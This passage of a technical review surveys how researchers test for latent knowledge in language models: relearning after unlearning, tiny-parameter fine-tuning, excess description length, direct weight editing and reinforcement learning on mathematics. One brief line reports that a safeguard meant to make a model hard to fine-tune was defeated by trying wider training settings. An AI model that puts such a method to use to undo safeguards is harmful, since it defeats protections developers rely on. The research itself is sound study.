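These experiments suggest a general test for latent knowledge. If a model that never had the knowledge needs N₀ training tokens to reach some score, and the tested model needs N, a large ratio N₀/N suggests that the tested model already had some of the knowledge. *Bits That Count* makes a similar comparison in bits of information. Deeb and Roger point out that many studies measure N but have no reliable N₀. Without N₀, researchers can't tell whether N is small or large.

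Marosi and Antal compared models that were never taught a skill with models that had it removed, using skills that are easy to define. One was the chess rule that a player whose king is in check must respond to the check. They trained some models on games without ever rewarding the correct prediction of a move made in check, and they trained others normally and then removed the skill, for example by unlearning. Starting from the same level of performance, the never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire the skill as the others needed to recover it. For a rule about writing molecules as text, the ratio was 4 to 11. For subject-verb agreement in English, it was only 0.8 to 2.7, partly because removal had never brought that skill down to the level of the never-taught models.

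The two groups also differ when further training leaves out the skill. Marosi and Antal continued training the models on everything except moves made in check, and measured the share of probability given to legal escapes, out of the total given to legal escapes and moves that left the king in danger. This share returned to 81–91% within 12 steps in models that had unlearned the skill by reversed training, but changed by less than 3 percentage points in models never taught it.

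But models that were never taught a skill can also learn it quickly, and this is the most serious confound. By the end of their training on the rest of the games, the never-taught chess models needed less than 1% as many tokens to learn the missing skill as an untrained model did, or 3.1–7.5% counting a warm-up that contained no examples of the skill. A researcher who compared them only with an untrained model might wrongly conclude that the skill had been hidden.

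Marosi and Antal tested whether the never-taught models were just better at learning in general. They scrambled the labels of the correct moves in a fixed way, creating a rule that was as hard for an untrained model to learn as the true one. The never-taught models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the true one, so they had learned something specific about responding to check from the rest of the games.

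Chess models trained only on games without checks had still learned most of what they needed to respond to check. Among the legal replies, they ranked the move actually played highest in 65–68% of cases, compared with 68–71% for fully trained models. They mainly struggled to recognise which moves were legal. A model can therefore have most of what a skill requires without having seen any examples of it, which makes it hard to class the skill as either absent or latent.

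This also affects how to read the *Deep Ignorance* result. Marosi and Antal note that 300 million tokens is 0.055% of what O'Brien and colleagues' models had trained on. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had seen only 3% of the usual amount of text about the programming language Rust. After they restored the missing text, the model closed half of its gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the tokens that an unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. The comparison is loose, because O'Brien and colleagues retrained on text entirely about the topic, while Rust made up about 0.2% of the web text. Still, 10,000 steps of resistance gives a minimum for the training needed to acquire the knowledge, and the actual amount may fall as models improve in general.

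The form of the answer can also distort the test. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) examined models trained to forget facts about authors. When given the opening words of the answer without the author's name, the model filled in the forgotten name about 90% of the time. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the sentence pattern. Fast relearning may therefore reflect how quickly that pattern returns, which could happen after training on almost any text with similar sentences.

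Slow relearning can also be misleading, because some safeguards are meant to make a model hard to fine-tune. Deeb and Roger tested one such safeguard. When they tried a wider range of training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got from the original model.

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, checked relearning and other tests on models already known to contain or lack certain facts, as Greenblatt and colleagues had done for elicitation. The facts were the birth cities of invented people. One model had never learned them. Another had learned and then unlearned them while Kaleem kept its lower layers frozen, which guaranteed that the facts were still encoded there. Kaleem scored each test by the chance that a randomly chosen fact gets a higher score in the unlearned model than in the one that never learned it, where 50% is no better than guessing. The models' answers gave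 52–55%, and relearning on other facts gave 65–80%. Most results from probes and the logit lens were above 80%.

Probes and relearning tests gave conflicting results on ordinary unlearning methods. After RMU, probes on a small Qwen3 model did no better than on a model that had never learned the facts (50–54%), but relearning gave 82%. Probes can therefore miss knowledge that retraining brings back. The amount a model relearns is also a poor measure of how much knowledge is left, because the RMU model gained 3.2 times as much from retraining as the original model, which had never unlearned anything.

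A simpler sign appeared in every unlearned model, where training had made the correct answer so improbable that its low probability revealed it. A model that has never learned about a person gives the true birth city roughly the same probability as any other city, but the unlearned models gave it far less. In the Qwen3 model with frozen layers, the average log-probability of the true city was about −70, compared with −11.4 in the model that had never learned it.

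## Mathematical reasoning unlocked by very small changes to the weights

Relearning tests measure how much training it takes to bring an ability back. Researchers can also limit how much of the model the training changes. If adjusting a handful of numbers makes a model much better at mathematics, those numbers can hardly contain all the mathematics, so most of it must have been in the weights already. The strength of this argument depends on how researchers measure the size of a change.

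### Training only a few numbers

*Intrinsic Dimensionality* is an early example of the approach. In full, *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) restricted fine-tuning to changes of the form

θ = θ₀ + Pv

where θ₀ stands for the original weights, P is a large table of random numbers that stays fixed, and v is a short list of numbers that training adjusts. Each number in v shifts all the weights at once, in a random direction. With only 200 numbers in v, RoBERTa, a language model with over a hundred million weights, reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. Pretraining lowered the number needed, and larger models needed fewer than smaller ones. The paper interprets this number as a description length, meaning how much it takes to specify a task to a model that already has the pretrained weights.

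*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) instead trained only randomly chosen individual parameters (numbers that training can adjust). Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version. Recovering 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered, across several kinds of task and model families.

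The number of trainable parameters needed also depends on the task and the data. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) found that a small image model needed more random dimensions to sort pictures into 100 classes than into 10, although it had nearly the same number of weights in both cases. In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024), training a random subset of weights performed nearly as well as full fine-tuning, but larger datasets required larger subsets.

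### Low-rank adapters

Most small updates to language models today use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the add-on that Niyigaba and colleagues tried on locked models. A layer of a transformer multiplies its input by a table of weights W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin tables:

W′ = W + AB

A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. An adapter of rank r therefore has r(d + k) parameters, compared with the d × k in W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights, and a rank-1 adapter for it has 8,192 parameters.

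At rank 1, A is a single column a and B a single row b, so for an input x the layer computes

W′x = Wx + a(b · x)

The adapter computes one weighted sum of the inputs, b · x, and adds the fixed vector a, scaled by that sum, to the output. This change is very limited, because each adapter can detect only one pattern in the inputs and can shift the output only along a.

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) added a rank-1 LoRA adapter to every weight matrix in the layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has about 32 billion weights. They trained the adapters on 1,000 problems with long solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and compared the result with full fine-tuning.

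| Benchmark | Original model | Rank-1 adapters | Full fine-tuning | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so the 73% means that the adapters gained 8 problems where full fine-tuning gained 11.

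Each adapter produces a single number per token, so the researchers could look up which text made that number large. One of the 448 adapters was consistently active on the word "Wait", which reasoning models write when they reconsider. The adapters responded more often than the model's ordinary neurons to mathematical symbols, answers and phrases that organise an argument. However, adding the adapters' directions to the model's activations gave inconclusive results, so it isn't clear that these categories describe what the adapters do.

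The 1,000 problems come from a project called s1, which had shown that so few examples were enough to train a reasoning model. In the thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026), one of the s1 researchers, interprets this as a sign that the ability to reason was already in the pretrained weights. But the dataset and the adapters are both large enough for the model to have learned something new. The solutions are long, so the dataset has roughly 10 million tokens. The adapters make up less than 0.03% of the model's size, but 0.03% of 32 billion parameters is almost 10 million.

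### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much smaller. They started from LoRA-XS, an existing method that first splits W into its main directions (the singular value decomposition, W ≈ UΣVᵀ) and trains only a small r × r table R that recombines them:

W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

Their own method, TinyLoRA, builds R from a few trained numbers v₁, v₂ and so on up to v_u, each multiplied by a fixed random table Pᵢ:

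W′ = W + UΣ(Σᵢ vᵢPᵢ)Vᵀ

Many layers can share the same numbers, so the whole model can have as few as one trained parameter.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model reached 91% accuracy when they trained 13 parameters and 95% when they trained 120. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written solutions, reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

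The 13 parameters take 16 bits each, for a total of 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Anyone with the original model and the fixed random tables could rebuild the trained model from those 26 bytes. That is far too little to store methods for solving mathematics problems, so the methods must have come from the original weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already there and that training changed only the style, for example by making the model write longer solutions.

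It is less clear how much the 13 parameters improved the model. The paper gives two GSM8K scores for the model before training, 76% in the text and 88.2% in a table that takes its baseline from another team. The improvement is therefore either about 15 points or only about 3. Pushkin and colleagues report 88.6% for a Qwen2.5 model of the same size when it is given only the question, which is closer to the higher baseline. Some of the 15 points may come from learning the answer format that the test expects.

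The improvement was larger on harder problems. For these tests, Morris and colleagues trained the model on 8,523 difficult problems:

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 55.2% |

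Training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the average improvement from full training, and training 196 gave 87%. The first and last rows come from the other team's evaluation, so differences in testing may explain some of the gains here too.

Llama-3 models needed updates of about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five parameters. One possible reason is that Qwen's pretraining data contained similar problems. If so, the small update may work partly by bringing out memorized examples. Larger models needed smaller updates, as in the 2020 work on RoBERTa.

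Morris and colleagues also hypothesize that reinforcement learning needs so few parameters because its rewards carry little information, all of it about whether the answer was correct. Each right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, so four sampled answers to each of 7,500 GSM8K problems over three rounds provide at most 90,000 bits. A written solution contains much more information, but most of it is wording that doesn't affect correctness, and supervised training makes the model imitate all of it. The comparison may exaggerate the difference between the two methods, because the written solutions weren't in the model's own style. The researchers note that supervised training on a model's own outputs could behave differently.

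### A direction that the base model already had

Small updates suggest that fine-tuning reuses what is already in the weights, but they don't show which parts it reuses. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for one such part by studying backtracking, in which a reasoning model stops partway through a solution and tries another approach, often after writing "Wait". Their reasoning model was a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on DeepSeek R1's solutions.

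The researchers had this model write 300 solutions, and ran both it and the original base model on the same text. For each model they computed

v = (average activation shortly before backtracking) − (average activation overall)

They used the tenth layer and positions about 8 to 13 tokens before the model changed course. The vectors from the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

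Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model's activations increased backtracking about as much as adding the reasoning model's own vector. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model's vector doesn't work just by making the word "wait" more likely, because a logit lens applied to it did not favour such words. It also had a much larger effect than random noise of similar strength, although the noise had some effect.

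So the base model had the representation but didn't use it for backtracking, and fine-tuning seems to have connected the two. This is evidence that fine-tuning built on an existing representation, but the backtracking was new. The vector is only one part of the mechanism, since it was active in much of the text, including places where no backtracking followed. The experiment covered a single reasoning model.

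### Excess description length

Neither the number of parameters nor the number of examples measures how much a model learned. One of the s1 solutions has about 10,000 tokens, while the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter. A model may also learn almost nothing from an example whose answer it already predicted with high probability.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure learning by how much the answers surprise the model along the way. If a model gives the correct answer a probability p, its loss in bits is −log₂ p. A probability of 1/4 costs 2 bits, and a probability of 0.81 costs about 0.3 bits. Computing the excess description length (EDL) takes three steps:

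1. During the first pass through the training examples, record the loss on each example just before the model trains on it.
2. Finish the training, including any further passes, and measure the average loss of the final model on new examples of the same kind.
3. Subtract this final loss from each recorded loss and add up the differences.

As a formula, with n training examples,

EDL = Σᵢ [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*)]

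where ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the loss on example i for a model that has trained only on the earlier ones, and L_test(θ*) is the final model's loss on new examples.

Suppose a model trains on 100 questions with four options each. It guesses at first, so its loss is 2.0 bits, and after training its loss on new questions is 0.3 bits. If the loss stays at 2.0 for the first three questions and then drops to 0.3, those three each contribute 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7 bits and the other 97 contribute nothing, so the EDL is 5.1 bits. If the loss instead falls by 0.017 bits after every question, the contributions shrink steadily from 1.7 towards zero and add up to about 86 bits. The model starts and ends at the same loss in both cases, so testing it only before and after training wouldn't distinguish them.

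The Alice and Bob story for Voita and Titov's probe measure also fits EDL, except that they now train the language model itself. The recorded losses add up to the length of Alice's messages. Subtracting n times the final loss removes the part of that length that even the finished model couldn't predict, which leaves what the model absorbed.

### What raises and lowers the total

Donoway and colleagues illustrate the measure with simplified cases. In one, the answers to the four-option questions are random, so each answer takes 2 bits to encode before training, and answers to new questions still take 2 bits afterwards. Even if the model memorises every answer it has seen, the EDL is zero because memorising doesn't help with new questions. The EDL can be negative if training makes the model worse at new questions.

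A single example can also be enough to show which rule a model should follow. The right response to "What is 2 + 2?" might be "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", depending on what the person wants. If a model has eight equally likely rules for responding and each gives a different response to this question, the correct response takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to encode. It also identifies the right rule, which improves all the model's later answers, for an EDL of 3 bits. A yes-or-no answer can also provide 3 bits if only one of the eight rules predicts "yes" and the answer is "yes", but on average it provides at most 1 bit.

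A model that has learned only the answer format can appear to have learned the task. If every training answer begins with "The answer is", the model soon predicts those words, and its loss drops quickly before it gets any better at the task. The researchers therefore recommend counting the loss only on the tokens that contain the answer. The same problem affects tests of small updates. Pushkin and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 showed that a model can score near zero just because its answers aren't in the notation that the scoring software accepts. Training that taught the model only this notation would look like a large improvement in mathematics.

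An ability made up of many separate facts behaves differently. Suppose there are K facts, each example shows one at random, and knowing a fact saves Δ bits whenever it comes up. With u = n/K, the average EDL per example is

EDL/n = (Δ/u)[1 − (1 + u)e^(−u)]

When a model has to learn K facts from n examples, the EDL per example rises at first, peaks when n is about 1.79 times K, and then falls. With 100 facts, the peak comes at about 179 examples. The first few examples contribute little because most new questions are about facts the model hasn't seen yet, so its final loss stays high. As the model covers more of the facts, each example contributes more, until repeats become common. When a model only has to learn which of its existing abilities to use, the EDL per example falls from the beginning.

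### Measurements on language models

*Bits That Count* reports both patterns in language models, on tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions. Donoway and colleagues describe the same programme of experiments, with models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and one trained on simple children's stories. As the dataset grew, EDL per token rose at first if the model was learning something new, but only fell if it already had the ability. When the researchers shuffled the answers, EDL dropped to nearly zero, as it should.

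The best evidence comes from changing what a model knows beforehand. In one experiment, researchers taught a model a skill such as multiplication in operator notation, then measured how much information it needed for the target task. Teaching the skill first reduced that amount by a factor of about 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from rising to falling. Since the target task was the same, the difference must come from what the model had already learned.

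The measurements also help predict when a small adapter will be too small. LoRA began to do clearly worse than full fine-tuning once the EDL per trained parameter passed a threshold, which was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for an existing ability and more than 1 bit for a new one. Donoway and colleagues don't yet have a theoretical explanation for these thresholds.

EDL doesn't measure how a model makes its predictions, so a low value could come from a shortcut as well as from a general skill. It is also low when the model was already good at the task. Donoway and colleagues define it only for supervised fine-tuning, so it can't measure what the model learned when the 13 parameters were trained with reinforcement learning.

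### Installing a command with 257 weights

A small change could also create an ability that the model didn't have. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WeightCode*, tested this by having Claude Opus 5.5 write programs that edit a trained network's weights directly:

W′ = p(W, I)

The program p reads the weights W and some information I about the new task, then computes the new weights without the gradual adjustments of ordinary training.

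One of the networks was a small transformer that translates commands from the SCAN benchmark into sequences of actions. It had learned to carry out commands such as "walk twice", but had seen "jump" only by itself. It scored 0% on commands that combined "jump" with other words. Claude received the rules for interpreting commands, 64 old commands and the one training example of "jump". Its program raised the score to 99.8% by changing 257 weights, and performance on the old commands stayed the same.

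Of these weights, 128 represent the word "jump" at the network's input. The program replaced them with the average of the numbers for "walk", "look" and "run". The other 129 determine the score of the jump action at the output, and the program set them so that this action is chosen when the other three have equal scores. It left the layers in between unchanged. Those layers could already repeat an action or apply a direction to it, and they now processed "jump" like the other verbs.

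Changing only the input did nothing, because the network produced the other three actions instead of the jump. Changing only the output gave 26.9%. With both changes, the network could jump twice, which it could not do before.

Whether the network already had this ability depends on what one counts. It could already combine words and actions, and its weights contained most of what the new commands require. But it never carried those commands out successfully, and fine-tuning it on the examples that Claude had received improved its score by little more than one point. The 257 numbers also contain less information than they seem to, since half of them are an average of numbers the network already had.

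The number of changed weights depends heavily on the method. When Li, Cui and colleagues trained the same network on commands generated from the rules, it reached 99.6% with 152,718 changed weights, 594 times as many. Someone who saw only this training run might think the network had needed to learn a lot.

The number of examples can be just as misleading. In another experiment, a network controlling an agent in a simple grid world could go to a named object but never picked anything up. With eight demonstrations, Claude's program raised the network's success at picking up objects from 0% to 98.4%. Training on the same demonstrations reached at most 1.1% if the network had to keep its old ability. Claude could draw on its own knowledge to work out the task and design a new detector for objects in front of the agent, so the eight demonstrations supplied only part of the information used to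 set the new weights.

### When there is nothing to reuse

Li, Cui and colleagues also tried to install an operation that the network's existing computations did not support. The network had learned eight operations on sequences of symbols, and the new one replaced each symbol according to a table. The program wrote this table into little-used parts of the network by changing 4,465 weights, about 2% of the total. Accuracy rose from 0% to 100% on sequences of the lengths used in training and reached 92.75% on longer ones.

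But when a task combined the new operation with an old one, the network got only 5.95% right. Fine-tuning on examples of the same rule gave 100% accuracy on these combinations too. The small edit had added a separate component that the rest of the network couldn't use. "Jump", by contrast, immediately worked in all the old combinations. How well an ability combines with older ones may therefore be a better sign of reuse than the size of the edit.

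This experiment shows that a small edit can create an ability, at least when the ability is as simple as a substitution table, which fits into a few thousand weights. General methods for competition mathematics don't fit into 26 bytes, so the case that the model already had the knowledge remains strong for Morris and colleagues' result. That case is weaker for an adapter with millions of parameters.

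A small update may reuse computation that pretraining did not produce. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), researchers gave transformers random weights and trained only the input and output layers. The transformers learned arithmetic and could recall associated items, even though the layers in between stayed random. Some useful computation is therefore available in a random network once training finds a suitable way to encode the inputs. To credit pretraining with an ability, researchers need to compare the pretrained model with a random one, training the same small set of parameters in each.

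### The same model can give different totals

Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL depends on the training algorithm, a problem similar to the one with counting changed weights. For example, one model trained with two different learning rates could produce both learning curves in the example with 100 questions. They consider this dependence reasonable because some algorithms extract information more efficiently than others, but they recommend using the same algorithm in any comparison.

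Alice and Bob agree on the algorithm in advance, and the bits needed to describe it don't count. Suppose their algorithm, like Claude's program, has the rules for commands built in, and it edits the weights after the first example. The loss would drop at once and the EDL would be tiny, so the new command would look like an existing ability. With ordinary training on the same network, the loss would fall much more slowly. A low EDL is therefore good evidence of a latent ability only if the algorithm contains no information about the task.

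Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by teaching a model a related skill before measuring EDL, as long as the algorithm stays the same. Any information built into the algorithm is then available to both versions of the model, which differ only in the earlier teaching. But researchers seldom have a version of a finished commercial model that lacks only the ability in question.

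## Reinforcement learning on mathematics: were the solutions already in the base model?

Researchers can download an open base model, train it on mathematics with reinforcement learning, and compare its performance before and after. The trained models score much higher on competition problems. Researchers disagree about whether the training taught the models new ways to solve problems or only made them more likely to produce solutions the base model could already write.

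### The training loop

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, for example eight.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward r of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The program computes each answer's advantage, which is how much better it did than the group: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.
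4. Training adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

This version of the loop is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and most studies of open models use it. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that problem.

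### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their trained versions on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, with k as high as 1,024. They wanted to know how many problems each model could solve at all, and an average score gives almost no credit for a problem solved once in 200 tries.

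For mathematics, the researchers used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, Llama-3.1-8B, and versions of these that another team had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems. The six benchmarks ranged from school mathematics to AIME 2024. The researchers sampled at temperature 0.6, drew only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, and allowed up to 16,384 tokens per answer. They gave the base and trained versions of each model the same prompt, with no solved examples.

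With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, which has many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The pattern was the same for programming tasks and mathematics problems with pictures, although the starting models in those tests had already had some fine-tuning.

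The trained models also solved mostly the same problems as the models they started from. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one stretch of about 50 programming tasks, the trained model solved 20, and the model it started from had solved 19 of those.

Yue and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500:

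| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The evidence that this kind of training fails to widen coverage is stronger than the evidence that it narrows coverage. Most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, by which time pass@256 on Omni-MATH had hardly fallen. On MATH500, pass@256 changed by at most five problems out of 500. One of the five other training algorithms the researchers tried, Reinforce++, finished slightly above the base model on the Omni-MATH test (69.7%).

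The narrowing may occur because trained models give less varied answers. Raising their temperature until their output was as varied as the base model's helped a little, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

### Checking the base model's solutions

A model with hundreds of attempts may get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand. They looked at GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had 25 such problems and wrote at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that the model could guess without any working, they found valid reasoning from the base model on 5 of 6 hard problems and from the trained model on 4 of 6. Luck matters less in programming, where a solution has to pass every test.

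They also measured how surprising the trained model's solutions were to the base model, using perplexity:

PPL(y) = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | problem, earlier tokens))

T is the number of tokens in the solution y. A perplexity of 1.25 means the base model gave the tokens an average probability (geometric mean) of 80%. The trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the base model's more typical solutions.

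This is weaker evidence than the pass@k curves. It comes from 16 solutions per model to each of two problems, and perplexity is an average over the whole solution, so it can hide a single unlikely step. If one token in a 600-token solution has a probability of 1 in 1,000 instead of near certainty, the perplexity rises by only about 1%, even though the base model would almost never take that step.

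### Distillation from a stronger model

Distillation is fine-tuning a model on solutions that a stronger model wrote. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, using the output of its reasoning model R1. Yue and colleagues found that the distilled model's pass@k was clearly above the base model's at every k they tested, from small to large.

This comparison shows that pass@k can detect wider coverage when it occurs, so the result for reinforcement learning isn't just an artifact of the measure. The model fine-tuned on R1's text gained new solutions because that text contained information that the base model's own samples did not. This goes against the common description of fine-tuning on examples as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery.

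### The reweighting formula

Li and Liu explain the difference with a standard result about reinforcement learning. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives answer y, and q(y) the probability after training. Developers often reward correct answers but penalise the model for moving away from the base model, so training maximises

average reward − β · KL(q ‖ p₀)

The KL divergence measures how far q has moved from p₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible q is

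q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where R(y) is the reward. Training thus multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the base model answers a problem correctly once in 1,000 tries, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.1. The factor for correct answers is e¹⁰, about 22,000, so their weight becomes 0.001 × 22,000 = 22, while wrong answers keep a weight of 0.999. The chance of a correct answer rises to 22/(22 + 0.999), or about 96%. If the base model had been right once in a million tries, the chance would rise to only about 2%. A benchmark score can therefore rise sharply even when training has only amplified answers the base model already gave occasionally.

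The formula describes the best possible result, not how training reaches it. With a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a group of eight answers contains a correct one less than 1% of the time, and an answer the model never samples earns no reward. In practice, this sampling limit matters more than the penalty. Yue and colleagues left the penalty out of most of their training runs, and when they added one, β was 0.001. Taken literally, the formula with so small a β would allow almost any correct answer to become nearly certain, however rare it was at first.

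The formula also can't explain a fall in pass@256. According to the formula, training raises the chance of a correct answer on every problem, so pass@k should rise for every k. The losses that Yue and colleagues measured must come from something the formula leaves out. The most likely causes are that training uses only a limited number of samples and that all problems share the same weights. Strengthening the solution to one problem can therefore weaken a rare solution to another.

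For Li and Liu, training that only changes probabilities within a model's accessible support (what it can practically produce on a finite budget) is elicitation, and training that enlarges this support is creation. They distinguish four regimes:

- **Demonstration-covered elicitation:** the model already produces the behaviour fairly reliably and good examples of it exist, so training only makes it steadier.
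- **Tail reweighting:** the behaviour is rare in a single attempt but turns up in many, and rewards can make it common.
- **Barrier-crossing discovery:** success takes a series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling seldom completes. Training has to be combined with search, tools or rewards for partial progress.
- **Unsupported:** the base model gives the behaviour no probability at all, so rewards have nothing to strengthen until new information comes from elsewhere.

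The results of Yue and colleagues fit tail reweighting. The boundaries between the regimes are not firm, however. A language model gives every text some probability, so the unsupported regime is strictly a limiting case. Li and Liu acknowledge that there is no single way to measure accessible support. The line between a tail and a barrier also depends on how many samples are drawn.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

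Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. A weak model can therefore look capable when measured by pass@1024 on AIME. To address this, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed CoT-pass@k, which is calculated like pass@k but counts an attempt only if both its chain of thought and its final answer are correct.

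They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek judged each chain of thought several times. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-pass@k at every k up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data ended.

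This is a serious objection to the AIME results, and Yue and colleagues' hand checks don't answer it because they covered only a handful of AIME problems. But the difference was small on MATH500 and AMC 2023, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva even by the stricter measure. Minerva has more free-form answers, which are harder to guess. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to DAPO's training data, which had only mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge can also make mistakes, although the researchers checked some of its decisions on the hardest problems by hand.

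They also prove that rewarding answers alone can improve the reasoning. Let c be the share of samples with correct reasoning, a the chance that correct reasoning gives the right answer, b the chance that faulty reasoning does, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. With a large group, the average advantage is

(1 − c)(a − b)/σ for correct reasoning and −c(a − b)/σ for faulty reasoning

As long as a is greater than b, GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely without checking it. The theorem is compatible with reweighting, though, because training can only make correct reasoning more likely if the model already samples it.

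### Longer training and harder problems

Another reply is that the experiments were too short. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL, a 2025 paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, suggested that earlier studies had trained on a single subject and stopped before the models could explore enough. It reported new reasoning patterns after longer training, but also some loss in pass@k. Yue and colleagues found that more training lowered pass@256 in a 450-step run, but they used only 2,000 problems from one subject, so the run doesn't test ProRL's suggestion. AceReason-Nemotron reported gains in pass@k up to k = 1,024, including on recent programming problems, where guessing can't explain much of the gain.

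Training longer doesn't help with a problem on which every sample fails, because all the advantages stay zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this. They sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find problems the model could barely solve and problems it just failed to solve. They chose ten of each, fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to these twenty, and then ran GRPO on a larger set of suitable difficulty. They did this three times, remeasuring difficulty before each round.

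Averaged over five models and three benchmarks, the curriculum models' pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than the base models'. With ordinary RLVR, it was 0.5 points lower. Counted across all five, the base models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts. The curriculum models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

These models did gain coverage, but they also received a teacher's solutions, so it is hard to attribute the gain to the rewards. There were only a few dozen of these solutions, far fewer than in ordinary distillation, but they were for exactly the problems where the model had nothing of its own to reinforce. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues relied on to judge AIME solutions, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt in these tests. Something other than mathematical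 ability, perhaps a limit on answer length, may have held it back. If it was a length limit, part of the gain could come from learning to work within it.

### Reinforcement learning early in pretraining

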